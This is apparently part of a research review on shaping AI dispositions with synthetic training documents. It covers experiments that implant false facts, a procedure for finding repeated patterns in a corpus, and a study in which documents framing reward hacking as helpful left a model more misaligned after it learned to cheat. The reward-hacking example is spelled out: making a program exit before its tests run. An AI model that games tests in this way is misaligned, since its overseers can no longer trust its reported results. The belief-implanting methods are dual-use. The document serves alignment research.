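Slocum and colleagues revised a set of low-quality documents meant to teach a model a false fact. Removing contradictions and stating the fact more directly helped considerably, while making the documents more realistic mattered much less. For an alignment corpus, this suggests varying the situation and the type of document while keeping the principle the same.

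Brazilek and Tidmarsh took this approach further by deliberately repeating phrases such as "welfare considerations" and "sentient beings" across all their documents, to strengthen the association with compassion. They built each document from a random choice among 50 institutions, 40 subject areas, 8 document types and 7 styles of reasoning, which allows 112,000 combinations. The 77% score shows that combining variety with repetition can work, but not whether the repeated phrases contributed.

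#### Patterns that only appear in the whole corpus

Repeated wording and structure can also teach a model things the developer didn't intend. Researchers at Google DeepMind generated training conversations to give Gemini 3 Flash several good traits, including a willingness to ask for clarification when a request is unclear. Each conversation looked reasonable alone, but the model asked for clarification in so many of them that it started doing so all the time, even for questions like "What is 1+1?"

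Asking was the right thing to do in almost every example, so the model could lower its training loss by learning to always ask, without learning when to ask. The same could happen with an alignment corpus in which every AI faces a dilemma and reports it to a human. A second pass over such a corpus would repeat the imbalance, and so would new documents generated from the same prompts.

The team built a procedure to find these patterns before training:

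1. **Scan.** A language model reads several batches of examples and lists the structures, phrases and behaviours that recur within each batch.
2. **Cluster.** The procedure merges similar items from different batches and drops any that appeared in only one.
3. **Count.** A language model checks a larger sample for each remaining pattern, using both a loose and a strict definition, to estimate how common it is.

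Using the procedure on documents written for midtraining, the researchers found a common plot in which a character criticises Gemini's decision and then suddenly realises it was right. They thought this sent a confusing signal, so they told the generator to avoid it. Language models also tend to reuse the same character names. Developers can reduce this repetition by putting randomly chosen names in the generation prompts.

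To test the procedure, the team removed all conversations containing one of two common patterns and retrained the model. Removing answers that opened with a direct verdict on the user's claim cut the rate of such openings from 52% to 41%. Removing answers that opened with emotional reassurance cut the rate of those from 26% to 20%. Most of each habit remained, so much of it must have come from elsewhere in the training. The changes also had little effect on the model's score on a test of whether it would endorse a user's delusions, so a developer who looked only at that score wouldn't have noticed either habit.

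Google DeepMind also found that its first midtrained models could list the intended traits better than before but didn't reliably show them in conversation. Several early attempts also severely reduced the models' general ability. The researchers eventually got better results by planning what each document should show and why, rewriting drafts, and starting from a model that hadn't had post-training. They changed several of these things together, so they can't say how much each one helped.

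### When 200 million tokens didn't have the intended effect

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested whether documents can change what a model learns from later training. They studied reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating, for example by making a program exit before the tests can run. Models that learn to do this sometimes become misaligned in other ways. One known remedy is to tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this case, so that it doesn't learn to see itself as generally bad.

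The researchers tried to get the same protection from documents. They generated about 56,000 documents, or 200 million tokens, that present reward hacking as a helpful way for developers to find flaws in their tests. They mixed these with an equal amount of web text and trained a 70-billion-parameter model on the mixture for one pass. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on coding problems it could solve only by cheating.

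After training on the documents, the model described reward hacking more favourably and kept to that view when another model argued against it. But after learning to cheat, it became more misaligned than models trained without them. On a combined misalignment score, the runs with documents ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 and the runs without them from 0.25 to 0.36. Putting the same message in the prompt during training did prevent the wider misalignment.

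The documents made up half of the mixture, so a low share can't explain the failure. The corpus was also ten times the size of the one Slocum and colleagues normally used to implant a fact. Even before the reinforcement learning, the documents had made the model more misaligned on one test, and mixing in more ordinary text didn't remove this effect.

In a second experiment, a smaller corpus did work as intended. Its 19,000 documents (59 million tokens) linked reward hacking to consequentialism, the view that an action's outcomes determine whether it is right. After the model learned to cheat, it gave more consequentialist answers to ethical questions. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create a new association more easily than they can break an existing one, such as the link between cheating and being a bad AI.

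The study's biggest limitation, according to the paper, is the scale of its training, since 200 million tokens is tiny compared with pretraining. A larger corpus or more passes might have worked. But the model already expressed the intended view after one pass, so a developer choosing the number of passes from the model's stated beliefs would have seen no reason to continue.

### Passes at a fixed share

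No published study appears to have measured how a model's disposition changes with the number of passes over an alignment corpus when the corpus's share of pretraining or midtraining is fixed. The experiments above change the number of tokens, the content of the documents or the stage of training, so they can't separate the effect of repetition from the effect of the corpus's share.

The closest substitute is another false-fact experiment, in which Slocum and colleagues kept the number of training steps fixed but used fewer documents and more passes. For the more plausible facts, they could cut the number of documents substantially without weakening the model's belief. For facts that plainly contradict common knowledge, repetition was worse than new documents. With one such fact, training on 2,000 documents for about 20 passes, instead of on 40,000 documents, reduced the rate at which the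 model expressed the belief from 80% to 50%.

With a single pass, the model usually needed 2,000 to 10,000 documents before it started to answer as if a fact were true. Repeating a smaller set worked well for plausible facts, so some of the benefit of a larger corpus probably comes from the extra training rather than the extra documents.

In a separate test, the researchers trained only a very small set of added parameters. One pass over 40,000 documents worked poorly, but ten passes worked well. Some practitioners who implant facts this way also report informally that, for the same total number of tokens, three passes over fewer documents can change behaviour more than one pass over a larger set.

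These results make moderate repetition look reasonable, but they come from fine-tuning models that were already post-trained. The documents covered one fact at a time and usually made up half or more of the fine-tuning text. In a pretraining run, an alignment corpus would make up a much smaller share of the text, cover many principles, and have to keep its effect through all later training.

The difference between plausible and implausible facts may also matter for alignment. If a model has learned from pretraining that AIs usually scheme against people, the idea of an honest AI may be as hard to instill as a false law of physics. New documents could then help considerably more than extra passes over the same ones. If honest AIs are already plausible to the model, a small corpus repeated several times might be enough. Nobody has tested whether dispositions follow the same pattern as beliefs.
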